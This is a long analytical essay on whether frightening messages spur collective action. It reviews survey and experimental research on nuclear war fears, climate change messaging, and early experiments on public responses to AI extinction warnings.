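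Together, these answers imply that people thought they had roughly a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Fiske compares these people to a friend with cancer who faced the same odds, said she was afraid when asked, and otherwise went on with her normal life. Most adults reported fear and sadness when an interviewer raised the subject, but they seldom thought about it.

Powell cites a December 1983 survey in which 60% of Americans said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war after pollsters had raised the subject. When people had to choose the country's main concern that month, 18% chose something related to nuclear war and 52% chose the economy. Economic problems outranked nuclear war every year from 1982 to 1994. A campaigner who saw only the 60% figure would badly overestimate how much nuclear war mattered in people's daily lives.

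Even fewer people took political action. Most did not write to politicians, sign petitions, or join or give money to antinuclear groups. Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, found this gap between beliefs and behaviour unsurprising, because most people do almost nothing about any political issue beyond voting, if they vote. She also warned psychologists who were active in the antinuclear movement about false consensus, the tendency to assume that other people share one's own attitudes. A psychologist who feels that something must be done may conclude that a calm neighbour is suppressing the same feeling.

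### Activists and survivalists

A small minority did act, some by trying to prevent a war and others by preparing to live through one. Fiske's synthesis allows a rough comparison of the three groups:

| | Most adults | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of nuclear war | Fairly unlikely | Higher than most adults thought, in some studies | Fairly high |
| Can citizens help prevent it? | Mostly no | Yes | No |
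| Could they survive it? | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Worry | Seldom | More than most, in some studies | Little |
| Typical action | None | Letters, donations | Shelters, stored food, evacuation plans |

Most Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, so activists' opinions weren't very different from everyone else's. But activists thought about nuclear war more, for several minutes a day, and had a stronger sense of political efficacy, believing that citizens working together could make a war less likely. They also had friends and relatives who approved of their activism.

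Activists also had an unusual sense of responsibility. Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw found in 1983 that they blamed governments for the danger but thought citizens had a moral duty to reduce it. Such a sense of duty may lead people to act even when they doubt that acting will change anything.

Almost all of this evidence is correlational, and activism could cause the traits that seem to explain it. A person who joins a local group spends evenings discussing blast damage, meets hopeful people, and makes friends who approve of campaigning. After a year she would score high on salience, efficacy and social support, even if she had joined only because a neighbour asked her.

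### Psychic numbing

Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had studied survivors of Hiroshima, offered a different explanation of why most people did nothing. He thought the danger was so terrible that they shut off their feelings about it, which he called psychic numbing. In his view, people who seemed calm might be more disturbed than they looked, and the effort of not feeling drained the energy they would need to act.

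Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti based a critique of the antinuclear movement on this idea in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1986). Their main target was a speech that activists called the "bombing run". In it, Helen Caldicott, the paediatrician who had revived Physicians for Social Responsibility, described what a nuclear warhead would do if it exploded overhead. Many activists traced their involvement to this speech, and hundreds gave versions of it themselves. But by 1984 the organisation's director, Jane Wales, thought its time had passed. She had realised this when somebody interrupted a speech to say that the audience knew all that and to ask what they could do.

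Sandman and Valenti conceded that experiments mostly showed stronger fear appeals working better, but the audiences in those experiments started out unconcerned about tetanus or seat belts, and the message gave them a reason to care. Frightening pictures of house fires may persuade people to buy a smoke alarm, but they don't help someone who is already in a burning house, least of all someone who denies that it is burning. By the mid-1980s, they argued, nearly everybody knew how bad a nuclear war would be. Another graphic description of a nuclear attack would revive the committed and startle the few who were still apathetic, but it would make people who were already numb withdraw further.

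They proposed four alternatives:

- **Anger** at the people responsible for the arms race, because it directs attention outward, whereas guilt and depression turn it inward. A study of peace activists in the early 1960s had found that fear and anger were their most characteristic emotions.
- **Love**, which meant talking about the people and places that listeners wanted to protect. An experiment from the same period had found that threats to the family won more support for community fallout shelters than threats to the individual.
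- **Hope**, which meant describing both a plausible world without nuclear weapons and some achievable steps towards it.
- **Action**, starting with something small. People who collected signatures had noticed that passers-by were more likely to read a leaflet after signing a petition than before, perhaps because they then wanted a reason for having signed.

They added that the first action should be easy, public and visibly effective, and that campaigners should not make newcomers feel they know or care too little to belong. Much of this advice is sensible whether or not people are numb, because indifferent people also need an easy first step and busy people need some reason to think it worthwhile.

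Sandman and Valenti called their prediction about numb audiences a wager, and hardly anyone had tested it. Experimenters had good ethical reasons not to frighten people who were already terrified. Polls give Sandman and Valenti's diagnosis some support. According to Powell, 47% of Americans in 1981 chose the answer that they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds, while 18% said they thought and worried about it frequently. But the 47% knew they were avoiding the subject, and putting aside a problem one can't solve takes much less effort than the draining struggle Lifton described.

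Clinicians found deep fear in some of the people they interviewed, but many of those people were peace activists or had chosen a therapist known as one. Fiske concluded that finding out whether everyone else felt the same would require in-depth interviews with a representative sample, which nobody had done.

Numbing is also hard to measure, because the main sign of it is the absence of a reaction. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, a review of research since 1987, describe one attempt from 1991. The questions asked whether people thought nuclear war a critical issue, whether they tried to learn about it, and whether they discussed or blocked their feelings about it. Somebody who simply finds arms control dull would look numb on most of these. A stricter test would check whether inactive people react physically to images of nuclear war while reporting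 that they feel nothing. (Numbness to large death tolls is a separate idea, and can be true of somebody who is wide awake to the danger.)

### Did frightened people do more?

Several studies found that the people most frightened of nuclear war did more about it than others, contrary to the idea that fear paralyses people. The psychologist Bem Allen argued at the American Psychological Association's 1986 convention that fear of nuclear war moves people to act against the arms race. Fiske cites work in which activists reported more worry, anxiety and anger than other people, but less hopelessness.

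*The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 116 adults, found that people who felt more distress about nuclear war believed more strongly that citizens could reduce the danger, both individually and collectively. They also trusted political leaders less. Together, the study's measures of belief, emotion and ways of coping predicted how politically active people were.

The link between distress and efficacy could mean that fear is compatible with hope, contrary to the view that frightened people feel helpless. It could equally support Lifton, if people can bear to feel afraid only when they see a way out. Distressed people in the study also reported more attempts to avoid the subject, so the same person may alternate between avoidance and activism. The sample was better educated than the public, and the researcher advised caution about the results.

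A larger body of data suggests that fear of nuclear war took at least two separate forms. Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, whose 1986 study Powell describes, analysed surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They distinguished nuclear concern, meaning frequent worry about nuclear war, from nuclear despair, meaning the belief that annihilation is likely and that humanity will probably not survive. The two were uncorrelated. Concerned students were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while despairing students were less interested, distrusted institutions and tended not to take part.

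This finding would reconcile the two sides if a warning could raise concern without raising despair, but the surveys don't show that warnings caused either. Despairing students were also more likely to feel worthless and dissatisfied with life, so their despair about humanity's future may have been part of a wider unhappiness. Telling them about arms control would not necessarily have made them hopeful.

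### Experiments on antinuclear persuasion

Sharon Wolf, Larry Gregory and Walter Stephan (1986) applied Rogers's protection motivation theory to antinuclear activism. According to Fiske, who had seen the work before publication, people were more inclined to take antinuclear action if they thought a war would be both terrible and likely, and also if they felt politically capable and thought political action worked. From this and similar studies, Fiske concluded that campaigners should never frighten people without offering a politically effective remedy that ordinary people can carry out.

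Health researchers give the same advice about smoking or tetanus, which suggests that the theory also applies to a collective threat. But Wolf and colleagues predicted people's intentions, which are a poor guide to political behaviour.

McClenney and Neiss compared methods of persuasion in a 1989 paper containing three studies. In the first, watching a film depicting nuclear war had no significant effect on people's psychological responses. In the second, an experiment, people received either a message meant to frighten them, a message meant to strengthen their sense of efficacy, or plain information. The researchers then recorded who took political action on arms control.

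Men who received the frightening message were less likely to act than men who received either of the others, while women who received it were more likely to act. The researchers attributed the difference to upbringing, arguing that men learn to respond to fear with a "macho" denial of it. Both men and women who showed less denial were more likely to act.

If the result is real, averaging men and women together could hide opposite effects. A campaign group whose meetings attract mostly women might truthfully report that fear works, while one that recruits army veterans might report, just as truthfully, that it backfires.

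But subgroup results like this difference between men and women often fail to replicate, and the experiment didn't test the explanation about upbringing. Women also respond somewhat more to fear appeals about health, which is partly consistent with the result. Because the experiment compared the three methods with one another, it can't show the effect of combining a frightening message with a sense of efficacy, as Fiske recommended.

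In the third study, which used statistical modelling, people's attitudes affected their behaviour only through their intentions. This helps explain why the very wide support for disarmament produced so little activity, since a person can favour a policy for years without ever planning to act on it.

### The nuclear freeze

The freeze campaign gave frightened people a specific demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 more than a million people marched to Central Park in New York, the largest political demonstration the country had seen. Sandman and Valenti wrote that the campaign attracted millions of new activists that year because it offered them credible hope. The campaign also put referendums on ballots, so supporters could act by voting, which many of them already did.

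Fear was also high at the time. Powell averaged the polls for each year and found that the share of Americans who thought nuclear war likely or inevitable peaked in 1982, at about 40%. The timing fits the theory that people act when a frightening threat comes with a usable remedy. But we can't tell from the timing whether the fear or the remedy mattered more, and both had a common cause in the Reagan administration's arms build-up and its talk of fighting a nuclear war.

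The nuclear freeze campaign had passed its peak by 1983, and that autumn a freeze resolution failed in the Senate. Sandman and Valenti wrote that by 1985 many of the new activists no longer saw any hope in the freeze, and that some had found other approaches while others had gone back to doing nothing. Yet people were almost as worried as before. In a poll repeated with the same wording, 86% said in September 1983 that they worried at least a little about nuclear war, and nearly 80% still did in November 1985. Worry evidently wasn't enough to keep the movement going once its demand looked unattainable. Other things happened in those two years, including Reagan's re-election and a change in his tone towards Moscow, so a loss of efficacy is a plausible but unproven explanation.

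Another weakness of the freeze, which its supporters could not easily fix, was that it would have left every existing weapon in place. During the panel discussion that followed *The Day After*, an audience member asked whether everything in the film wouldn't still be possible under a freeze. Carl Sagan, a panelist, replied that a freeze would be an excellent first step. A demand modest enough to seem achievable may not remove the danger that frightened people, whereas abolishing nuclear weapons would remove it but would strike most people as hopeless. Sandman and Valenti's advice to start with small successes depends on people accepting a long sequence of steps, which is harder when a movement describes the danger as imminent.

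Even at its height, the campaign involved few people compared with the number who agreed with it. A million marchers were less than half a percent of the population, while more than three-quarters of Americans supported a mutual freeze. This was an enormous mobilisation by the standards of American politics, but Fiske's typical adult did not take part.

### Nuclear winter

The publicity for nuclear winter described a more frightening threat and offered a weaker remedy. Sagan and four colleagues had calculated that in their baseline case, a 5,000-megaton war, smoke and dust would cut daylight to a few percent of normal and lower land temperatures to about −25°C, killing crops and livestock. People would not be able to escape by digging a shelter or flying to New Zealand. Sagan announced the findings in *Parade* in October 1983, before the paper appeared in *Science*, and hired a public relations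 firm to help publicize them.

Sagan knew that readers might turn away, so his article warned them about denial and urged them to steel themselves and read on. A box headed "Something you can do" suggested writing to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and *Parade* offered to deliver the letters. Powell points out how small a response two letters were to the threat of the worst catastrophe in human history. Sagan's second article, "We Can Prevent Nuclear Winter", published the following year, made recommendations only to governments.

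The same difficulty arose at the scientific conference in Washington that launched the theory. An Indonesian member of parliament told Sagan that all his country could do was pray and prepare for the worst. Sagan answered that the legislator could do a lot more than pray, but didn't say what. Ordinary readers of *Parade* had more reason than a legislator to feel powerless. Commentators on the left and right said that Sagan's and the film's new images of nuclear war might leave the public in despair.

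Polls show little sign that the publicity for nuclear winter and *The Day After* made Americans more worried about nuclear war. The share who worried "a lot" was 51% in June 1983, 59% in late September and 60% in early December, and the publicity for both fell between the last two polls. If each poll questioned about 1,000 people, the earlier 8-point rise is probably real, while the later 1-point rise could easily be chance. Between the first two polls, the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace. Those deaths seem to have alarmed people more than the two warnings, which were among the most heavily publicised of the decade.

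The share of Americans who said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war did rise, from 53% in March 1982 to 63% in November 1985. The publicity may have contributed, since both the theory and the film were about what survivors would face. But most people already felt that way before hearing of either, and not wanting to survive a nuclear war is different from believing that nobody can prevent one.

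In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published calculations that predicted something closer to a "nuclear fall" than a nuclear winter, serious enough to ruin harvests but unlikely to kill everyone. By then "nuclear winter" was in popular use, and the milder estimate did little to change that. Sagan had taken the theory to the public before publishing it in a scientific journal, so that it would reach more people sooner. This won the idea an audience, but the public heard the most extreme version first. A campaigner who did the same with a less memorable idea might have lost credibility.

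### After the Cold War

Fewer people expected a nuclear war as relations between the superpowers improved. In Powell's averages, the share who thought one likely or inevitable fell from about 40% in 1982 to 22.5% in 1991. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Powell pooled answers to questions about different periods, from "the next few years" to ever. The lowest figure, 12.5% in 1986, comes from a single survey, and one of its two questions was about war with China. The general decline is plausible, though, and it followed events, since campaigns had not caused either the decline or the earlier worry.

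Researchers lost interest at about the same time. Kause, Fiske and colleagues searched for every study of people's responses to nuclear weapons published between 1987 and January 2024. They found 256 articles, most of them from the end of the Cold War or the years after 2020. The older studies typically measured how worried people were, especially children and teenagers. The newer ones, mostly by political scientists, examine whether the public would approve of using nuclear weapons in a conflict. These newer studies reveal little about what would lead citizens to join a campaign, because they concern what people would let their governments do.

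Kause and colleagues reviewed 256 articles, of which only nine studied activists and only ten measured action with a validated scale. These scales relied on self-report. Fewer than a quarter of the articles used representative samples of the general population, and four studies were preregistered. A handful of later papers used protection motivation theory to predict antinuclear activism, but most of the 483 authors published only one article on nuclear weapons. Kause and colleagues classified the studies but did not pool their results, so their review offers no new estimate of whether fear leads to action, and the best evidence is still largely the evidence Fiske had in 1986.

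Russia's nuclear threats during the war on Ukraine that began in 2022 gave researchers a chance to study a frightened public again, with larger samples and better methods. Kause and colleagues found few articles on how the war changed people's responses.

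## Frightening messages about climate change

Climate change is another collective danger that psychologists have studied, this time with large experiments. Nobody could randomly choose which Americans watched *The Day After*, but researchers can give half their participants an alarming article about global warming and the other half something else. The first of these studies led to the common advice that fear does not work, but later experiments suggest that its effect depends on what you want people to do. The same message can make people much more willing to spread the word without making them support new policies or make any effort themselves.

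### The studies behind the advice

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), which has been cited more than 1,200 times, is the usual source for the advice against frightening messages. It reports two studies of how people respond to pictures and symbols of climate change. Alarming images caught people's attention and made the subject seem important, but they also tended to make people feel less able to do anything about it. Less threatening images that connected with everyday life engaged people more. *Evolution of the Knowledge Mapping of Climate Change Communication Research*, a review, adds that shocking pictures of large-scale disasters may put people off taking part.

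These studies show how pictures made people feel, not what they did afterwards. A photograph of a collapsing ice shelf, like *The Day After*, shows a threat without recommending a response, so Witte's model would predict viewers' helplessness. The finding is a good reason not to put disaster pictures on a leaflet by themselves, but it does not establish the much broader claim that "fear won't do it".

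Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* that dire messages can increase denial. Many people like to believe that the world is just and that people get what they deserve. A prediction that climate change will ruin the lives of children who did nothing to cause it threatens this belief. People can protect the belief by deciding that the prediction is wrong.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, students at Berkeley in the first experiment answered questions about their politics and their scepticism about global warming, and rated statements such as "justice always prevails over injustice". They then read a news article that began with facts from the United Nations climate panel. For half the students, it ended with apocalyptic consequences, and for the other half with possible solutions, such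 as technology to cut carbon emissions. A second summary by the association, *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire*, reports that students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith in science.

The second experiment tried to change people's belief in a just world instead of only measuring it. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people in 15 American cities unscrambled sentences and then answered questions about climate change. Half got sentences saying that justice will prevail, and the other half got sentences saying that it often won't. Feinberg and Willer concluded that both experiments supported their explanation.

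The second experiment had about 22 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.84 or larger, nearly three times the average effect of a fear appeal. In the first experiment, the two endings differed both in how frightening they were and in whether they offered a remedy, so either difference could have changed the students' views.

Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), a team that included both original researchers, described the 2011 result in a way that favours the second explanation. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, they wrote that among people with a strong belief in a just world, "dire and solvable" messages had reduced scepticism and "dire and unsolvable" messages had increased it. On that description, a dire message worked when it offered a remedy, which is close to what Witte would have predicted and doesn't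 support the advice to make warnings less frightening.

The same team called its original studies underpowered, noted that public opinion had shifted since, and proposed several replications with a total of 6,860 people. Campaigners shouldn't base their strategy on those original studies.

### Republicans and Democrats

In 2012 the communication researchers Sol Hart and Erik Nisbet reported a boomerang effect in a study of American partisans. They gave 240 adults simulated news stories about the health effects of climate change and varied who the victims were. Identifying with the victims affected Democrats and Republicans differently. The stories pushed the parties further apart on climate policy, and support for the policies fell among Republicans.

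This study had only 240 participants, a small sample for a finding about one party, yet its result became a standard example of why bad news about the climate doesn't persuade conservatives. If a third of the participants were Republicans, there were 80, and even a comparison of two groups of 40 could reliably detect only an effect of about d = 0.63 or larger. The larger experiments on corrections and political arguments found very few boomerangs, which is a reason to expect that the effect is smaller than this study could detect, or absent.

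Many climate studies can't help settle whether a message backfires, because the researchers tested their messages only on people who already accepted that climate change was real. Loh and Ren made this criticism of an experiment that compared several ways of motivating people to act, and warned that messages chosen this way might backfire among deniers. In *Reply to Loh and Ren*, Sinclair (2025) and colleagues agreed that researchers should check for backfire before anyone uses a message widely, and ran new analyses that included people whatever they believed. Campaign groups that test leaflets on their own members have the same problem, because the people most likely to react badly aren't members.

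### A threat appeal that failed to replicate

Some experiments seemed to show that fear works. In 2018 Chris Skurka and colleagues reported that a threat appeal about climate change could make young adults see more risk and intend to do more activism. A humorous appeal could also increase their intention to take part.

The same researchers then ran a preregistered replication, reported in Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues' *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, with the same materials, questions and design and a similar sample. According to FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in a public record of replications, the main effects did not reappear. The only result that replicated was that humour made people aged 18 to 21 see more risk but did not persuade older participants.

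Neither side can rely on its early experiments, because Feinberg and Willer's evidence that dire messages backfire came from small samples, and a second attempt failed to replicate Skurka's evidence that threatening messages work.

### One alarming message in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger test, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers collected behavioural scientists' ideas for making people care about climate change and chose 11 to test. They randomly assigned participants to one of these or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to make people feel bad.

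The researchers then measured four outcomes. People rated four statements about climate change, such as that it is a global emergency, and said how much they supported nine policies. They also said whether they would share a post about the emissions saved by eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could plant up to eight real trees by doing a tedious task. They had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each page they finished paid for one tree.

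| Outcome | Average effect of the doom and gloom message | Effect on people who doubted climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Small or none (the best of the 11 added 2.3 points out of 100) | No reported backfire |
| Support for climate policies | Small or none (the best of the 11 added 2.6 points out of 100) | Lower support |
| Willingness to share the post | Up 12.1%, the largest gain of the 11 | Also up, though not among the most extreme doubters in every case |
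| Trees planted | Fewer than in the control group | Fewer |

The doubters in the last column are people with low to moderate belief. Sharing also increased among people who generally did not believe in climate change. A different message, an appeal to work together with others, put the most extreme doubters off sharing.

The result for policy support comes closest to confirming Hart and Nisbet's boomerang. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the doom and gloom message reduced support among people whose belief in climate change was below about 65 on the 100-point scale. The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because they estimated people's prior belief with a statistical model instead of asking about it before showing the message. The average participant scored 85.7, so these doubters were a minority, though in some countries they may decide elections.

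The large gain in sharing also needs some caution, because it measured only stated willingness to post and left out the third of participants who didn't use social media. The post was a diet tip and wasn't itself alarming. Still, the 12% rise is several times larger than any effect the 11 ideas had on belief or policy support, and it fits research showing that people are drawn to negative news.

The fall in tree planting is the most worrying result for campaigners, and the hardest to interpret. The interventions that reduced planting also took longest to complete, so people may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the 11 interventions increased planting, but the doom and gloom message was not among them. They also suggest that vivid bad news may have made planting a tree look futile, which would be the helplessness that critics of fear appeals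 predict, but they did not ask participants whether they felt that way.

The researchers also considered whether people who had just supported a policy or agreed to share a post felt they had done their part. They thought this unlikely because people who supported more policies also planted more trees. But that pattern only shows that keen people do more of everything. A keen person might still have planted six trees instead of seven because she had already agreed to share the post.

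### Measuring effort a second time

Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, tested the same 11 ideas with a better measure of effort. Their sample was 3,055 of the participants, from Bulgaria, Greece, Nigeria, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, who did another task after the tree planting.

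Each person first clicked as many boxes as possible in ten seconds. Then, in each of 24 rounds, they chose between resting for ten seconds, which earned 3 credits for a charity, and clicking at 50% to 95% of their maximum, which earned 4, 12 or 20 credits. Half the rounds benefited a charity that cuts carbon emissions, and the other half benefited one that feeds hungry people. Resting and working took the same time, so people could not finish sooner by resting.

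People in the control group worked slightly more for the food charity. Those who had read the doom and gloom message did not show this preference. Their willingness to work for the climate rose by about 3 percentage points relative to food, the opposite of the result for trees.

The evidence for this gain is weak, though. Cutler and colleagues scored work for the climate relative to work for food, so the gain could reflect less work for hungry people instead of more work for the climate. If the control group chose to work in 60% of the climate rounds and 63% of the food rounds, and the frightened group chose to work in 60% of both, the score would improve by 3 points without any extra work for the climate. The researchers also tested 11 ideas without adjusting for the number of tests, and the doom and gloom result (p = 0.036) only just passed the usual threshold. If none of the ideas worked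 and the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would pass. The message also had no reliable effect on their other measure, a model of how much each person discounts a reward because it takes effort.

Cutler and colleagues give several reasons why the two tasks produced different results. In their sample, 61% of people planted the maximum number of trees, which left little room for any message to increase planting, while only 27% reached the maximum on the clicking task. They also excluded people who failed checks of attention or understanding, and found that this might account for the difference. The analysis included only 52% of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the clicking task. A frightening message seems to have little effect on effort, and whether the effect is slightly positive or slightly negative seems to depend on how you measure it.

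### Letters from 2050

If facts about the climate don't move people, a more personal message might. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* with American parents of a child aged 15 or under. Everyone read about two versions of 2050, one after limited climate action and one after strong action. A control group read them as a dry policy report. A second group read them as AI-written letters from a person living in 2050. A third group gave their child's name, age, gender and location, and read letters from that child as an adult.

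The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letters and 0.54 for the child's. They did not change support for a package of climate policies. Compared with the report, the differences were −0.01 and −0.05 on a 7-point scale, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.2. Parents could also keep a 50-cent bonus or give it to a tree-planting charity. Those who had read letters were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to give it away, which could easily be chance. Letters from the parents' own child did no better than letters from a stranger.

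The letters raised empathy by 0.63 points but did not increase support for climate policy. In the survey answers, each extra point of empathy went with 0.52 more points of policy support, so if empathy caused support, the letters should have added about 0.33 points. The simplest explanation is that people who care about future generations already supported climate policy, and feeling more empathy for ten minutes doesn't make someone care in that way. Frightened parents also supported climate policy more, by 0.25 points for each point of fear, but this doesn't show that frightening other parents would increase their support. The letters couldn't test this, because they didn't make parents any more afraid than the report did.

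Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, the analysis included only the 1,654 who opened both versions of the future, as Powdthavee and colleagues had planned. That left 659 in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the groups started out equal in size, about 82% of parents opened both parts of the report, compared with 64% and 59% for the stranger's and child's letters. Perhaps the letters took more work to open, or some parents didn't want to hear from their child in a ruined world. Either way, the parents who remained in the letter groups were probably the more willing ones, which should have made the letters look better than they were.

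### Reactance and the demand for sacrifice

These findings don't establish why doubters withdrew their support for climate policy after the doom and gloom message. Reactance is one possible explanation, since climate policies can restrict how people travel, eat and heat their homes. Data from the 63-country experiment allow a rough test. Three of its nine policies were taxes on fossil fuels, airlines, and foods such as meat and dairy. Most of the other six offered benefits, such as better public transport or more protected forest. Support should have fallen mainly for the taxes if doubters felt their freedom was under threat, but for all nine policies if they had stopped trusting whoever wrote the message.

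The Swiss experiments in *When Visual Communication Backfires* measured reactance to appeals to cut carbon emissions, but they did not test fear, because they varied other features of the images. The background to the experiments suggests that what people are asked to do matters more than how the danger is described. Swiss campaigns spend millions of francs a year, and most residents will accept limits only if these suit their lifestyle. Only 43% would live in a smaller home, and the distance travelled by car and motorcycle has risen 26% since 2000.

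### Fatalism in surveys

Surveys find a lot of despair about the climate. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, in which 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. Agreeing with this statement doesn't necessarily show fatalism, because it can also be a way of expressing anger, and people who agree may still join climate marches.

Whether gloomy people do less depends on the kind of gloom. In a 2019 study of Americans, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues separated doubts that people were doing enough from the belief that nothing could be done, which is fatalism in the sense used here. People who doubted that enough was being done tended to support climate policy and be more willing to act politically, while fatalists tended to be less supportive and less willing to act. *Climate change anxiety, fear, and intention to act* describes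 a similar state, climate change helplessness, as the belief that climate change is beyond personal control, and links it to doing less for the environment. It also cites a model in which general anxiety was the best predictor of climate anxiety. So some people who despair about the climate would probably despair about something else if the climate were fine, and the same may have been true of some teenagers who despaired about nuclear war in the 1980s.

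In the more recent letters experiment, parents supported climate policy more if they thought the good future was likely, and also if they thought the bad future was likely. Fatalists expect only the bad one. The stranger's letters lowered parents' estimate of how likely the good future was by 0.42 points, and the child's letters lowered it by 0.30. The letters did not clearly change their estimate of the bad future. Powdthavee and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, vivid stories can make success seem less likely even when half of the story is about success.

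All these links are correlations, and as with nuclear war, inaction may produce fatalism as well as the other way round.

### The dispute over doomism

In 2017 the journalist David Wallace-Wells published "The Uninhabitable Earth", a long magazine article about the worst that climate change might do. Within days the climate scientist Michael Mann and two co-authors replied in the *Washington Post* that doomsday scenarios were as harmful as denial. Mann has since argued that "doomism", the claim that catastrophe is now unavoidable, has become a serious obstacle to cutting emissions. He says people who think it's too late stop pressing governments to act, which helps the fossil fuel industry as much as denial did.

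The evidence supports Mann's factual claims. Climate models suggest that warming would more or less stop once carbon dioxide emissions reached net zero, and every tonne of emissions avoided reduces the eventual damage. Cutting emissions therefore never becomes pointless, as trying to prevent a nuclear war might after a launch. But someone who says that the world will miss a particular temperature target isn't necessarily a doomist. They may be right, and may be campaigning harder because of it.

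Wallace-Wells and others think complacency is the bigger problem, because far more people are too relaxed about the climate than are paralysed by it. Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum in 2019 that she wanted leaders to panic rather than be hopeful. People who hold this view can cite an experiment reported in 2016 by Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding, in which a message about progress in reducing carbon emissions weakened people's motivation to do something about climate change. The message reduced their motivation by making the danger seem smaller and less distressing.

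I don't think this shows that hope in general breeds complacency, and the 63-country experiment is a reason to doubt it.

A hopeful message can tell people that the problem is on its way to being solved, as Hornsey and Fielding's did, or that people have solved similar problems by acting together. One of the 11 ideas that Vlasceanu and colleagues tested was of the second kind. It described the restoration of the ozone layer, and protests in the American Midwest that led five governors to plan a network for charging electric cars. It increased support for climate policy among people with moderate to high belief in climate change, and it made some doubters more inclined to believe in it. Evidence that campaigning works gives people a reason to join in, whereas they have a reason to stay at home if they are told that others are handling the problem.

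The two sides also have different people in mind. Mann worries about those who already accept the science and might give up, while Wallace-Wells worries about those who accept it but haven't noticed how bad climate change could get. A frightening article could discourage the first group and rouse the second, and the experiments have not followed either group long enough to count how many people it moves each way. They have also measured little of what the two sides care about. Vlasceanu and colleagues name activism, advocacy and civic participation as outcomes for future work, and *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) has since studied public, political and financial advocacy.

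Confident predictions from either side deserve some suspicion. In a forecasting exercise linked to the 63-country experiment, behavioural scientists predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did. But neither group's predictions about tree planting were more accurate than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work.

### Which outcomes fear changed

Fear reliably got people's attention and made them more willing to share climate information, even if they doubted the science. It did little to raise average belief in climate change or support for climate policy, where most participants already scored high, and it lowered policy support among doubters. It had a small effect on effort, increasing it on some tasks and reducing it on others. The first finding that fear increases intentions to become an activist did not replicate. These experiments did not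 measure whether a frightening message makes anyone vote differently, join a group or keep campaigning for a year.

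## Experiments on AI extinction warnings

Extinction by AI is a newer worry than nuclear war or climate change, and fewer people have settled opinions about it, so a single article might change their views more. Since 2023, researchers have tested the effects of warnings in about ten experiments, message tests and before-and-after surveys. The warnings usually made people more worried about AI, but almost none of the studies measured whether they also made people hostile or hopeless. Campaigners on the issue ran several of the studies.

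### A fearful article and a hopeful one

A master's dissertation at the University of Oxford makes the most direct comparison of frightening and milder warnings. Johanna summarised her dissertation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many members worry about extinction by AI. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read an article explaining that AI is advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misuse it or it gets out of control. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. The control group read none of the three.

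Participants then rated the risk of extinction from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In the fear group, 9% gave the highest rating, compared with 2% in the control group, and the share giving the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. This is good evidence against a large boomerang effect, because an article that provoked widespread denial should have increased the number of people who called the risk extremely low. It doesn't rule out a small group of readers who moved from 4 to 3.

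Readers found the fear article less credible, which reduced its effect. Frightening descriptions had the same cost in Ma's vaccination experiment.

The results for policy depended on which policy was proposed. Participants who read any of the three articles were more likely than the control group to want a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest on average among those who read the hope article, but the three articles did not differ significantly. If the groups were equal, each had about 300 people, and by the rule n = 16/d² the experiment would often have missed differences smaller than about d = 0.23. The hope article may therefore have a small advantage on regulation or none.

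Johanna attributes the hope article's higher average partly to readers' belief that regulation would work. That belief is the collective counterpart of response efficacy. People who felt more afraid also supported regulation more, so fear and confidence in the remedy both seem to have increased support.

The fear article produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for a pause was higher among people who felt afraid and lower among people who felt hopeful. Perhaps news that others are making progress on safety makes regulation look workable and a pause look unnecessary. If so, campaigns for a pause and campaigns for a regulator should use different messages.

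Readers of the fear article were slightly more inclined than the control group to look for more information and to start a conversation about AI risks in the next six months. Under Witte's model, many of them should have avoided the subject, because the article described a terrible threat and offered no remedy. A defender of the model could answer that the questionnaire offered remedies, and that ticking a box in favour of a regulator takes little effort or courage.

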